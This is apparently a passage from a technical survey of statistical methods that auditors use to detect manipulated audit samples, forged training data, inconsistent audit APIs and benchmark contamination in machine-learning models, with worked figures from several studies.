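| Adult (income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
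| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No increase |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A 10% sample had 500 rows for Adult and 2,000 for the other datasets. One sample in 100 passing the tests was enough to count as undetected, so these results are not detection rates, and the tests may have caught most of the other samples. This is a sensible way to measure the risk if the company knows the tests and can try them before it submits anything. Lafargue and colleagues think the authority should expect the company to know the tests.

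On four of the seven datasets, no undetected sample came close to the legal threshold of 0.8, a much better result for the authority than the earlier studies suggest. Lafargue and colleagues also ran the selection method of Fukuchi and colleagues against their own tests, on the Adult data. Only 5 of 10,000 samples passed all seven tests, and the highest ratio among them was 0.47. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which aims for equal rates and can't produce a smaller, less conspicuous improvement. Still, it suggests that the method succeeded earlier in large part because the detector didn't have the decisions.

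The table doesn't show the false alarms from the authority's tests. A sample counted as manipulated if it failed any of the seven at the 5% level, so false alarms add up here too. Before accusing a company of deception, an authority should count how often random samples fail at least one of the tests.

### How large a sample the authority needs

The table shows two reasons why selection can go undetected. On the income and travel datasets, the true ratio was already close to 0.8, so the sample needed only a small change. In the bank data, the ratio was far from 0.8, but only about 1% of people received the positive prediction. A sample of 2,000 contains about 20 of them, and a ratio based on so few people varies a lot by chance.

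A simple calculation shows how much each of these matters. If women have the lower approval rate, a sample reaches a ratio of 0.8 when

(women's approval rate) − 0.8 × (men's approval rate) ≥ 0

Suppose the true rates are 30% and 60%. The left side is then −0.18 in the full data. In a random sample of 100 women and 100 men, its standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.8² × 0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.06

A sample with a ratio of 0.8 is thus three standard errors from what the authority would expect. Random samples get that far in this direction only about once in 700 times. If the insurer approves 60% of men's claims and half the sample are women, these are the sample sizes at which a ratio of 0.8 becomes equally suspicious:

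| True ratio | Rows needed |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 200 |
| 0.70 | 2,000 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 |

An insurer with a true ratio of 0.7 is clearly below the legal threshold, but with a sample of 500, the authority would struggle to prove that the insurer had cherry-picked its records.

Rare approvals have a similar effect. If the insurer approves 1% of men's claims and 0.35% of women's, the authority needs almost 9,000 rows, even though the true ratio is only 0.35. With 2,000 rows, a ratio of 0.8 is only 1.4 standard errors from the expected value. This fits the result for the bank data, where even a ratio of 1 went undetected with 2,000 rows.

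Lafargue and colleagues call sample size the most effective defense against this kind of manipulation. The calculation supports this only if the authority knows the approval rate in each group. Without that reference data, an auditor can't run the test, even with 8,000 submitted rows.

Adding more tests seems to help less. Leaving out both tests based on maximum mean discrepancy hardly changed the results. The largest change was in the bank data, where the highest undetected ratio in a 20% sample rose from 0.80 to 0.85. The Kullback–Leibler tests were more useful. The divergence is infinite if a sample contains a row that the full data lack, so these tests caught samples in which the company had altered people's records. The authority could also catch such samples by looking up each submitted row in the full data.

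Images are harder to compare, since two photographs can show much the same thing with very different pixels. Lafargue and colleagues tried a model that predicts whether people in photographs are attractive. Its rates of positive predictions for people with and without heavy makeup had a ratio of about 0.35. They ran the tests on features that a neural network had extracted from the images. With a 10% sample, the tests usually missed manipulations that raised the ratio to 0.95 or more, but with a 20% sample they caught every manipulation that raised it above 0.7.

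One recommendation is that auditors not let the company select the sample freely, and that they keep the right to see the full data or request more. If auditors draw the sample themselves, they don't need to test whether the company drew it fairly. But the full data also come from the company, and they are useful only if they record the decisions that customers actually received.

### Comparing two access routes

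An auditor can check a model's decisions by obtaining them in two ways and comparing the results. Some companies give auditors an interface, called an *audit API*, through which the auditor's software can send cases to the model and receive its answers. The company controls this interface and could connect it to a fairer model than the one it uses for customers. A later version of *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found that TikTok's official API and its public interface gave different results, which they could notice only because they had access to both.

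An auditor with only API access can't detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. The company sees the auditor's questions and knows how the auditor will measure fairness. Some set of answers must pass, since otherwise every company would fail and the audit would be pointless. The company can return those answers, which look just like the answers of a fair model.

The remedy is a second source that the company doesn't control, such as the decisions that ordinary users see. An auditor of the insurer could collect decision letters from customers, send the same claims through the API, and count how often the API's decision differs from the letter. If the auditor could match every letter to its claim perfectly, a single difference would show manipulation.

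In practice, the two sources rarely fit together so well. A letter might give the customer's name but not their sex, which the API requires, and an auditor who guesses the sex from the name will sometimes be wrong. Even an honest company will then produce some conflicts. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore test whether there are more than the guessing errors would explain. If the matching is right with probability *p*, and the company has altered a share *g* of its answers, the probability of a conflict in any one comparison is

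*g* × *p* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *p*)

For an honest company, *g* is 0 and this equals 1 − *p*. The number of conflicts follows a binomial distribution, so the auditor can calculate how many are too many.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried this on the Adult data, guessing gender from names with 94.2% accuracy. Using 127 of 750 queries as cross-checks, they detected the manipulation 70% of the time. By their formulas, an honest company would produce about 7 conflicts on average in 127 cross-checks, and a test at the 5% significance level would flag more than 12. A company that altered 10% of its answers would produce about 19 conflicts and be detected about 94% of the time. If it altered only 5%, the detection rate would be about 54% with 127 cross-checks and about 97% with 500.

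The auditor needs to get *p* from a source such as a census or a survey, because a company that supplies the figures itself can pass off its altered answers as matching errors. In the example, 19 conflicts would look normal if the company persuaded the auditor that the names were right only 85% of the time.

This check compares answers case by case, so it can find changes that a two-sample test would miss. If the API approved 50 claims that the insurer had denied, and denied 50 that the insurer had approved, the overall approval rate would be the same in both sources, but the check would find 100 conflicts. It also separates failing the fairness test from failing the consistency test, which call for different legal responses. A company can fail either test or both.

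### Labelled data that the provider does not know

An auditor who can get samples only from the company can use cases for which the right answer is known. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) develops this idea. It assumes a difficult case for the auditor, in which the company recognises the audit and receives all the questions before answering any.

The auditor begins with a *prior*, the set of models one could reasonably expect from an honest company. If the auditor has labelled data, the prior can be the set of all models whose error on those data is below a threshold *τ*. A company that wants to hide unequal treatment has to change some of its answers. If too many answers become wrong, the error reaches *τ* and the auditor detects the manipulation.

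Suppose the auditor has 500 claims from men, of which 300 deserve approval, and 500 from women, of which 250 do. Any set of answers that approves both groups at the same rate must be wrong on at least 50 of the 1,000 claims. This minimum error rate, here 5%, is called *δ*.

The detection rate is the probability that the manipulated answers fall outside the expected set, given that the company's real model was inside it. If *δ* is 0, the right answers already treat the groups equally, so making the company's answers equal doesn't push them out of the set, and the detection rate is 0. If *δ* equals *τ*, the rate is 100%. For values of *δ* in between, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* gives a lower bound that depends on the ratio of *δ* to *τ*.

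A rate of 100% would be bad for honest companies. With *δ* and *τ* both at 5%, the auditor would flag every set of answers that approves the groups equally often, including those of an insurer whose model really does approve them equally often. The threshold has to let at least some fair models pass, and a dishonest company can take advantage of that leeway.

How easily a company can hide altered answers depends on how predictable the task is. If good models get 2% of the claims wrong, an extra 5% of wrong answers stands out. If they get 27% wrong, as the model for the public coverage data did in Lafargue and colleagues' experiments, the auditor has to allow so many errors that 5% more could easily pass. Experiments on photographs and census data showed the same pattern. The company could easily hide a lot of unfairness when the auditor didn't use the check. Using it, the auditor could prevent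 manipulation on the more predictable tasks, but on the others the company could still hide altered answers among ordinary errors.

The method also depends on keeping the auditor's prior secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* proves that a company that knows the prior perfectly can always appear both fair and honest. A public dataset is therefore a poor source of labels. Even private labels may soon stop being useful, because the company sees the claims during the audit and can work out the right decisions before the next one.

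## Checks that look for other signs of forgery

Forged training data can match the audit data more closely than chance would normally allow, so a nearly perfect match can be a warning sign. Other checks examine individual rows, where the records came from, or traces the training data left in the model.

### Agreement that is too close

If both samples are honest and reasonably large, the size of Welch's *t* (ignoring its sign) averages about 0.80. It falls below 0.063 only 5% of the time. Luck and colleagues published average values of *t* for three features of ACSEmployment, and the forged data gave much smaller values than the honest data:

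| Feature | Group | Honest data | Forged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No job | 0.65 | 0.003 |
| Age | Job | 0.71 | 0.011 |
| Education | No job | 0.80 | 0.036 |
| Education | Job | 0.95 | 0.130 |
| Military status | No job | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| Military status | Job | 0.87 | 0.176 |

An auditor could therefore flag values of *t* below 0.063 as well as large ones. For a single comparison, this would falsely flag another 5% of honest providers. Four of the six forged averages fall below the threshold. Luck and colleagues did not test such a rule. The thresholds and rates are calculations from their averages, so they don't show how well a real detector would perform.

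The averages still put a limit on what happened in individual runs. The size of *t* can't be negative, so if it averages 0.003, it can reach 0.063 in at most about 5% of runs. The age comparison for people without a job would thus have caught about 95% of the forged datasets or more. For people with a job, the same argument gives at least 82%. (This assumes that Luck and colleagues averaged *t* without its sign, as the honest values suggest.)

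Applying the rule separately to each of six comparisons would flag up to about 26% of honest providers if the comparisons were independent. It would be better to flag a dataset only if all six values are small, say below 0.28. The comparisons for people with a job use different rows from those for people without one, so the two groups of comparisons are independent for honest data. That keeps false alarms at or below 5%, however strongly the three features are correlated. For the forged data, all six values averaged over runs are below 0.28, though the values in some individual runs may not have been.

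Levene's test, which compares spreads, shows the same pattern. Its statistic should average about 1 for honest data. The averages ranged from 0.48 to 1.65 for honest data and from 0.0003 to 0.03 for forged data.

Luck and colleagues anticipate that an auditor might find such close agreement suspicious. They reply that a provider can settle for a looser match at a greater risk of failing the audit, but they don't measure how much the risk grows. Their reply is convincing for a single feature, because honest values of *t* cover a wide range. It is less clearly convincing when an auditor combines many comparisons, since all the discrepancies together would then have to look like chance.

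Data that nobody forged can also match the audit data too well. If a regulator requires the training data to contain the same share of women as the population, and the auditor balances the audit data in the same way, *t* for sex will be close to zero. The auditor should leave out any feature that either side balanced on purpose. Natural distribution shift is less of a problem for this check because it usually makes *t* larger.

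### Lessons from fabricated research data

Statisticians have long checked whether scientific results agree too closely with predictions. In 1936, Ronald Fisher re-examined Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, whose results were very close to the ratios Mendel's theory predicted. Fisher added up the squared discrepancies, each scaled by the variation expected from chance. The total should have been about 84, but he got about 42, and a total that low would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Fisher suspected an assistant who knew what Mendel expected, but he could not tell from the figures who was responsible, and scholars have argued about the explanation ever since.

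The anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a method for checking clinical trials for signs of forgery. A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance, so before treatment the groups' average age or weight should differ only by chance. Carlisle's method recalculates a p-value for each such *baseline variable* from the published averages and standard deviations, then combines them into one value for the trial. In the version described here, a combined value near 0 means the groups are suspiciously similar, and a value near 1 means they are suspiciously different. If the trials were properly randomised and the method's assumptions hold, 5% of them should have values of 0.05 or less, and another 5% values of 0.95 or more.

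Carlisle used this method in 2012 to analyze one researcher's trials, which led to an investigation and the retraction of 172 papers, according to Klang and Olsson (2026) in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*. In 2017, he applied it to 5,087 trials and found 15.6% in the two extremes, where 10% were expected. With a much stricter threshold, the method flagged about 1.6% of the trials that had not been retracted, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

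Klang and Olsson then tried it on 568 trials from all fields of medicine. They found that the groups were too similar in 7.9% of the trials and too different in 18.3%. Nine trials had a combined value of 0.001 or less, but fewer than one of the 568 would be expected to match that closely by chance.

Critics object that the method treats correlated variables as separate evidence. If two groups happen to have nearly the same average weight, they will probably also have similar average waist sizes, and the method counts this coincidence twice. Suppose a trial reports seven variables, and each pair of the scores that the method derives from their p-values has a correlation of 0.4. The combined score then has a standard deviation of 1.84 instead of 1, so about 19% of honest trials fall in a tail that should contain 5%.

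Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, simulated properly randomised trials modelled on 33 real ones and found that even moderate correlation among baseline variables could substantially increase the false alarm rate of this kind of test. The rate was also inflated without any correlation when there were many variables and some took only a few distinct values. When Klang and Olsson corrected for an assumed correlation of 0.4, the share of trials with overly similar groups fell from 7.9% to 3.3%, which is less than chance would produce. The excess of trials with overly different groups shrank but did not disappear.

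Reporting errors can also make groups look too similar. Authors sometimes confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, which could explain 9 of the 45 trials that Klang and Olsson found too similar. Rounding can make two different averages look identical. An auditor who calculates *t* directly from the rows avoids both problems but still must deal with correlated features.

One solution is to measure how closely honest data usually agree. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* took its reference distribution from the p-values of many authentic trials instead of from theory. An auditor with enough reference data could similarly split them into two parts at random many times and count how often the parts agree as closely as the provider's data agree with the audit data. The random splits preserve the correlations between features, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate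 them.

None of these surveys of published trials can give a detection rate, because nobody knows which trials contain fabricated data. Measuring one requires data known to be fake, so Chris Hartgerink and colleagues asked researchers to fabricate data and tested statistical tools on it. *Can I trust this paper?* cites their work for two common signs of manipulation: too little variation (because people tend to remove outliers) and unnaturally large effects. In Luck and colleagues' experiments, forged training data had variances close to those of honest data, so the first sign may be missing from such forgeries.

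Another approach is to train a classifier on examples of real and fake data. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* did this with 100 real samples of molecular measurements and 50 fakes, divided equally between training and testing. The researchers made the fakes by drawing random numbers within the observed range, reusing values from real samples, or repeatedly deleting values and filling the gaps with estimates. An auditor could copy this design, but a classifier trained on known methods of forgery may fail against a new one.

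Forgery seems much easier to detect with access to the underlying rows. Editors at the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and judged that 44% contained false data and 26% contained fabricated data. The journal editor T. Miyakawa asked for the data behind 41 papers with suspiciously beautiful results. The authors withdrew 21, and he rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match the results. An auditor who receives only a cryptographic proof can't inspect the data this way and has to decide beforehand which checks to run.

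A suspicious result doesn't establish fraud. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that statistics can reveal errors or improbable patterns, but only an investigation can determine their cause. Likewise, a provider's data matching the audit data too well doesn't prove that the provider forged them.

### Copied rows and impossible values

An auditor can also check whether the training data contains the audit rows. This *overlap check* is promising because the forged datasets in Luck and colleagues' experiments contained copies of those rows. Their theorem doesn't rule out the check, because it covers measures of a single dataset and overlap depends on both the training data and the audit rows.

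Some overlap between the audit data and the training data is normal. If a file records only age, sex and cause of damage, many customers will have identical rows. The auditor can find out how much overlap to expect by keeping a second sample from the same population secret and checking what share of its rows match a row in the training data. If the provider chose its training data without knowing the audit data, that share should be about the same for both samples.

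Suppose 10% of the 1,000 secret rows have a match. If the provider copied all 1,000 audit rows, every one of them will have a match, and the difference will be obvious. If it copied only 50, about 14.5% of the audit rows will have a match. That gap of 4.5 percentage points is about three standard errors, so the auditor will usually detect it. The auditor should also count near matches, because a copied row may have a slightly altered value.

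A clear excess of matches shows that the audit data influenced the training data, but not that the provider intended to cheat. An insurer that trained on a public dataset may have included the audit rows by accident. A secure computation could compare the rows in both datasets without revealing the training data to the auditor. Nobody seems to have published a test of an overlap check against this kind of forgery.

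Checking the training data for duplicates is also useful. If a file of 50,000 claims contains only 2,000 distinct rows, the auditor should ask why. The provider may have an innocent reason, such as repeating rare cases so that the model learns them better.

Duplicates can also undermine privacy guarantees. *Differential privacy* limits how much anyone can learn about one person's record from a trained model, usually by adding noise during training. In its simplest form, a privacy parameter of 0.5 means that including a record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.65. If the record appears ten times, that limit rises to about 148. Luck and colleagues point out that a provider can weaken privacy this way and still prove that it followed the private training procedure correctly. The provider doesn't need to know any audit data to do this, so checks that compare training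 data with audit data may not help.

A *validity check* looks for values that no genuine record could contain, such as 0.9 in a yes-or-no column or a customer who has held a driving licence for longer than they have been alive. It requires the rules for each column and access to the rows, but no reference data. The HOLMES protocol includes a simple version that checks ranges in secret. Luck and colleagues' method creates some forged rows by slightly changing one value in an audit row, so a strict check might catch those that end up with an impossible value. They did not test this, and it seems nobody else has.

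A check for impossible values can prove that a row is wrong, but not that someone forged it, because clerical errors also produce impossible values. The check also misses fakes made entirely of plausible values, such as the molecular samples that reused real measurements.

If the provider reports only summary statistics, an auditor can check whether the averages are possible, as the *GRIM test* does for published research. For example, the average of 20 ages in whole years must be a multiple of 0.05, so 42.33 can't be right. But with 50,000 rows, the possible averages are only 0.00002 years apart, so almost any reported figure will pass.

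### Records signed at their source

Luck and colleagues suggest using digital signatures to verify where training records come from. Each person would sign their own record with a private key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. The provider would then prove in zero knowledge that every training record has a valid signature from a different person. It couldn't produce this proof if it had changed a signed record or entered the same person's record more than once.

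They propose this mainly to protect differential privacy, but it could also prevent some forgery that deceives accuracy audits. If the provider had the signatures, it could still include each genuine audit record once, but it could not add altered versions.

It is hard to decide who should sign each part of a record. A customer can confirm their age and the cause of the damage, but not whether the insurer ought to pay. That label would need a signature from someone independent of the insurer, perhaps a claims assessor. Someone must also verify that each signing key belongs to a real person, because otherwise the provider could invent customers and sign their records itself.

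Signatures don't prevent selection either. An insurer with 200,000 signed claims could choose the 50,000 that suited it best. Luck and colleagues ran no experiments with signed records. They leave designing an efficient scheme, and proving it secure against more general forgery, to future work.

### Verifying that the model used the submitted data

These checks are useful only if the provider actually trained its model on the data it submitted. Cryptographic proofs of training can establish this but are too slow for large models. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method that requires less computation.

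The provider gives the auditor a *training transcript*, which contains the data in the order the model saw them, the training code and settings, and *checkpoints* (copies of the model's parameters saved during training). The auditor sees all of this and must keep it confidential. Choi and colleagues leave open how to combine their method with secrecy from the auditor, so the method would suit a regulator with full access better than the insurer's auditor.

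The auditor could rerun the whole training process, but this would take as much compute as the original run, and small hardware differences would still prevent an exact match. Rerunning only a few segments is practical but would probably miss the forgery if the provider falsified a modest share of all segments. Choi and colleagues therefore look for a trace that the auditor can check in every segment.

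They use the fact that a model temporarily overfits to examples it has just seen. Its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts an example, drops more for those examples than for others. They define

memorisation of an example = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on this example)

In experiments with the language models GPT-2 Small and Pythia, average memorisation of examples was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on them, then gradually faded. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 70 million. It also appeared when a GPT-2 model went through the same data twice. The pattern did not match when researchers tested a different data order, so the check can expose a false claim about the order used in training.

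The auditor can also estimate how many of the reported examples the provider skipped. For each example, the auditor measures how much memorisation increased during the segment, then sets a threshold so that 10% of the held-out examples fall below it. If the provider skipped the whole segment, about 10% of the reported examples should also fall below the threshold. If only 2% do, the provider skipped at most about a fifth:

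share skipped ≤ (share of reported examples below the threshold) / (share of held-out examples below the threshold)

Choi and colleagues report that this check can detect even small omissions. The auditor needs only a sample of the examples from each segment, and verification can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used for training. Sometimes the auditor also has to rerun a small fraction of the training steps.

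A provider might instead construct a false dataset that appears to lead to the same model. Requiring the provider to derive the model's starting parameters and the data order from the dataset, using a public algorithm, makes this harder. Changing the dataset then changes both, so the provider can't easily design examples for a particular moment in training.

Choi and colleagues say their methods catch all the attacks published against earlier schemes of this kind, but they don't prove that new attacks will fail. They also expect an efficient check to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. This gap is serious because a few wrong labels can do a lot of harm. Hardware noise can also make rerun steps harder to compare, as Suliman and colleagues later found with forged training logs.

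The method can stop a provider from showing the auditor a clean dataset while training on a forged one, so that an overlap or validity check covers the rows used in training. It can't show that the data are genuine, because a provider can train on the same forged data it reports.

### Finding under-represented groups from the model's answers

An auditor who cannot see the training data can sometimes infer what was in it by querying the model. Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022), in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, developed a method to detect whether the training data contained too few people from one group. They consider cases where the records within each group are typical and only the groups' shares are wrong.

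The auditor first trains a model on representative data, using the same learning algorithm as the provider. The auditor then uses a simple classifier to distinguish the two models by their average performance on batches of examples. If the provider's training data contained too few women, the models should differ in one way for women and in another for men. The auditor therefore measures how much better the classifier does on one group than on the other.

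Some difference will arise by chance. To find out how much, the auditor repeats the procedure many times with pairs of models that were both trained on representative data. Juarez and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of these honest comparisons would exceed it. They then measured the detection rate for men in income data and for white patients in data on the blood thinner warfarin:

| Share of the over-represented group | Detected, income data | Detected, warfarin data |
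|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% |
| 80% | 41% | 38% |
| 70% | 24% | 24% |
| 60% | 15% | 12% |

The method works well when a group is almost absent, but when one group makes up 60% of the data, its detection rate is only slightly above the 10% false alarm rate. Even at 80%, a flag may be weak evidence. If a fifth of all providers had trained on income data with 80% men and the rest on representative data, only about half of the flagged providers would have trained on unrepresentative data.

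Comparing the model's accuracy for the two groups can be misleading. When men made up 80% of the income data, the model was right 77.5% of the time for men and 80.3% for women. An auditor who assumed that the less accurate group was under-represented would have wrongly concluded that men were. But on one set of face photographs, when the training data had no non-white faces, this comparison detected the problem 99% of the time, compared with 64% for the new method.

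Juarez and colleagues also tested whether the method would flag other kinds of shift. They mixed photographs from two collections but kept the numbers of young and old faces equal. The method flagged 8% of the resulting models, in line with its false alarm rate.

The auditor needs representative data with correct labels and must know which learning algorithm the provider used. The auditor also needs to know the number of training examples, although Juarez and colleagues found they could relax this requirement. The method relies on the model overfitting to its training data, so it may work less well for models that generalise better.

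Juarez and colleagues argue that the provider can't reliably recognise the audit, because the auditor's queries look like ordinary ones. But they did not test the method against forged training data, and forged data can have the right share of each group. The method is more useful for working out why a model treats two groups differently.

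## Testing whether a language model was trained on benchmark questions

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. It serves as the audit data, but anyone can usually download it, often long before a provider trains its next model. If the questions or answers end up in the training data, the model is *contaminated*, and its score may no longer show how well it handles new questions.

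Providers often train language models on benchmark questions by accident, because their training data includes text from all over the internet, where people copy and discuss popular benchmarks. A provider can search its training data for passages that share runs of words with a benchmark and remove them, but *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes that reworded questions often get past such filters. Outside auditors usually can't search the training data, because many providers keep it secret, so they must look for traces of the benchmark in the model's behaviour.

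### Testing the order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the order in which a benchmark lists its questions. If that order is arbitrary, meaning any other order was equally likely, the dataset is *exchangeable*. A model that was not trained on the file should then not tend to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Training on the file several times can change this, because the model may memorise which question follows which.

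The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the benchmark. To test it, the auditor needs the probability that the model assigns to a given text, but not the training data or the model's parameters. In the simplest version, the auditor computes the logarithm of this probability for the whole benchmark in its published order and in *m* shuffled orders:

*p* = (number of shuffled orders with a higher log-probability + 1) / (*m* + 1)

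With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below about 0.01, and every extra shuffle means running the model on the whole benchmark again. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a second version. The auditor cuts the benchmark into, say, 50 consecutive parts and calculates for each part

*s* = (log-probability in the published order) − (average log-probability over shuffled orders)

A t-test then checks whether the average *s* is above zero. If the benchmark's questions are independent draws from one source, the false alarm rate approaches the chosen significance level as the number of parts grows. The auditor needs no reference data, because the shuffled benchmark contains the same questions as the original and so can't differ from it in topic or style.

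To find out how much contamination the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters and mixed ten benchmark files into its training data. These are the results for five of them:

| Benchmark | Questions | Copies in the training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.16 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.48 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.46 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
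| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

The other five files appeared between 10 and 100 times, and their p-values were too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. In further runs with one to seven copies, the test became reliable at around four copies. It therefore misses a benchmark that appeared only once in the training data, though Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single copy barely changed the score.

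Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest result on a single file was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. A Bonferroni correction for 31 comparisons lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0016, so they rightly treat this result as borderline.

The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the file is exchangeable, meaning that every order of its questions was equally likely, and many files may not be. MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, consists of 57 files. Oren and colleagues set aside 14 of them because the test had flagged GPT-2 or BioMedLM, neither of which could have memorised the questions. GPT-2 is older than MMLU, and BioMedLM was trained only on medical papers. The published order was probably easier to predict for some other reason, such as similar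 questions appearing next to each other.

This makes it hard to interpret the results of the later paper *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which applied the test to multilingual benchmarks at a significance level of 0.001 and flagged every model it tested except the base version of Gemma. The models may have seen the benchmarks, but one flagged benchmark, XQuAD, contains several questions about each paragraph. A file that lists those questions together isn't exchangeable, so the test could flag a model that never saw it. An auditor can check for this, as Oren and colleagues did, by running the test on a model too old to have seen the file.

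The test also checks only for word-for-word copies. It can miss reworded questions and models that learned from the sources behind a benchmark, such as the Wikipedia articles used to write its questions. Oren and colleagues designed it to detect accidental contamination and do not expect it to catch a provider that is trying to hide contamination.

### Combining many weak signals

*Membership inference* means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method is to measure the model's loss on the text, which tends to be lower if the model was trained on it. But loss is also low for simple, predictable text. Other methods therefore use only the words to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, or compare the model's loss on the text with another model's loss or with its own loss on a slightly altered version.

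Researchers often measure success by the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 50%, and these methods do barely better on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests this is because a model is usually trained on each text just once, among a huge number of others, and because texts inside and outside the training data often overlap so much that the distinction blurs.

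A weak signal can still be useful if there are enough texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a whole collection of texts. The auditor needs a *suspect* set, which the provider may have trained on, and a *held-out* set from the same source, which the provider can't have seen.

The auditor splits the suspect texts and the held-out texts into two parts each. For every text in the first parts, the auditor calculates 52 membership scores, then fits a linear regression to predict 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out ones. This shows which scores are informative for this kind of writing, since no single score works for all kinds. The auditor then applies the regression to the second parts, which gives one number per text, and uses a t-test to compare the average for suspect texts with the average for held-out ones.

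The null hypothesis is that the average is at least as high for the suspect texts as for the held-out texts. If the suspect average is clearly lower, the auditor rejects this hypothesis and concludes that the provider trained on the suspect set. The auditor needs the model's loss on each text, which providers don't always reveal, so Maini and colleagues suggest giving a trusted third party access to it. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses the model's responses instead of its loss, comparing them with those of two groups of reference models, one trained on the suspect set and one not.

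Maini and colleagues tested their method on the Pythia models, which suit the test because their training data, a text collection called the Pile, is public and comes with held-out texts. With 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts, the method produced p-values below 0.1 for the largest model on all 20 parts of the Pile. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts. To check for false alarms, they compared two halves of the held-out data with each other, and all 20 p-values were above 0.1.

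The threshold of 0.1 is stricter than it sounds, because each reported value combines the p-values from ten random splits and is below 0.1 only if those ten average about 0.01 or less. However, the false-alarm runs had only 500 texts per side, so they were less likely to detect a slight mismatch between the two halves.

That matters because a perfectly matched held-out set is rare outside such experiments. Maini and colleagues give the example of an author who has kept unpublished drafts of a book. To test a benchmark, an auditor would need unpublished questions that the same people wrote at the same time and in the same way.

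### When the held-out texts don't match

If the suspect texts are older than the held-out texts, or written in a different style, the model's loss on the two sets may differ for that reason alone. The test can then indicate that the model was trained on the suspect texts when it wasn't.

Maini and colleagues showed this with WikiMIA, a popular dataset for evaluating membership inference. It contrasts older Wikipedia articles, which a model was probably trained on, with articles from 2023 or later, which it can't have been trained on. One well-known method reached an AUC of about 0.7 on it. The AUC was still 0.7 when they replaced the older articles with Wikipedia texts from the Pile's held-out data, which the model had not been trained on either, so the method had been detecting the articles' age. When they compared articles in the training data with articles outside it from the same period,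 the AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that the problem went far beyond one dataset. They built simple classifiers that never query the model and therefore can't know anything about its training. On all eight datasets they examined, these "blind" classifiers beat the best published method. The table shows the share of training texts that each correctly identified on four of the datasets:

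| Dataset | False alarm rate | Best published method | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Captions of web images (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Physics and computing papers, February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The clues were often trivial. On WikiMIA, just checking whether an article mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of the training texts. In the Gutenberg books, a link in the preface had changed from ".htm" to ".html" between the two collections. Even a one-month gap was detectable, since papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or the file name of a conference submission.

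These results show that high scores on such datasets are no evidence that membership inference works, though they don't prove that it never does. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *SoK*. They found that on six datasets that more than ten papers had used, a classifier based only on word counts often beat the published methods.

Meeus and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of randomisation. Researchers had assembled the two sets after a model's release by guessing what its provider had used. Meeus and colleagues recommend using the random test sets that come with some open models, inserting random sequences into the data before training, or fine-tuning a model on a random part of a dataset. When none of this is possible, they suggest statistical corrections for the mismatch. An auditor of a finished, closed model will usually have to rely on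 these corrections.

Running a blind classifier before any such test, and stopping if it can tell the two sets apart, seems sensible but isn't enough to prevent false positives. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected posts by a single blogger, shuffled them at random and fine-tuned a model on some of them. They then applied dataset inference to posts that they had not used, and it wrongly reported training in all five settings. In the best-matched setting, a blind classifier had an AUC of only 52%, but dataset inference gave a p-value of 0.002.

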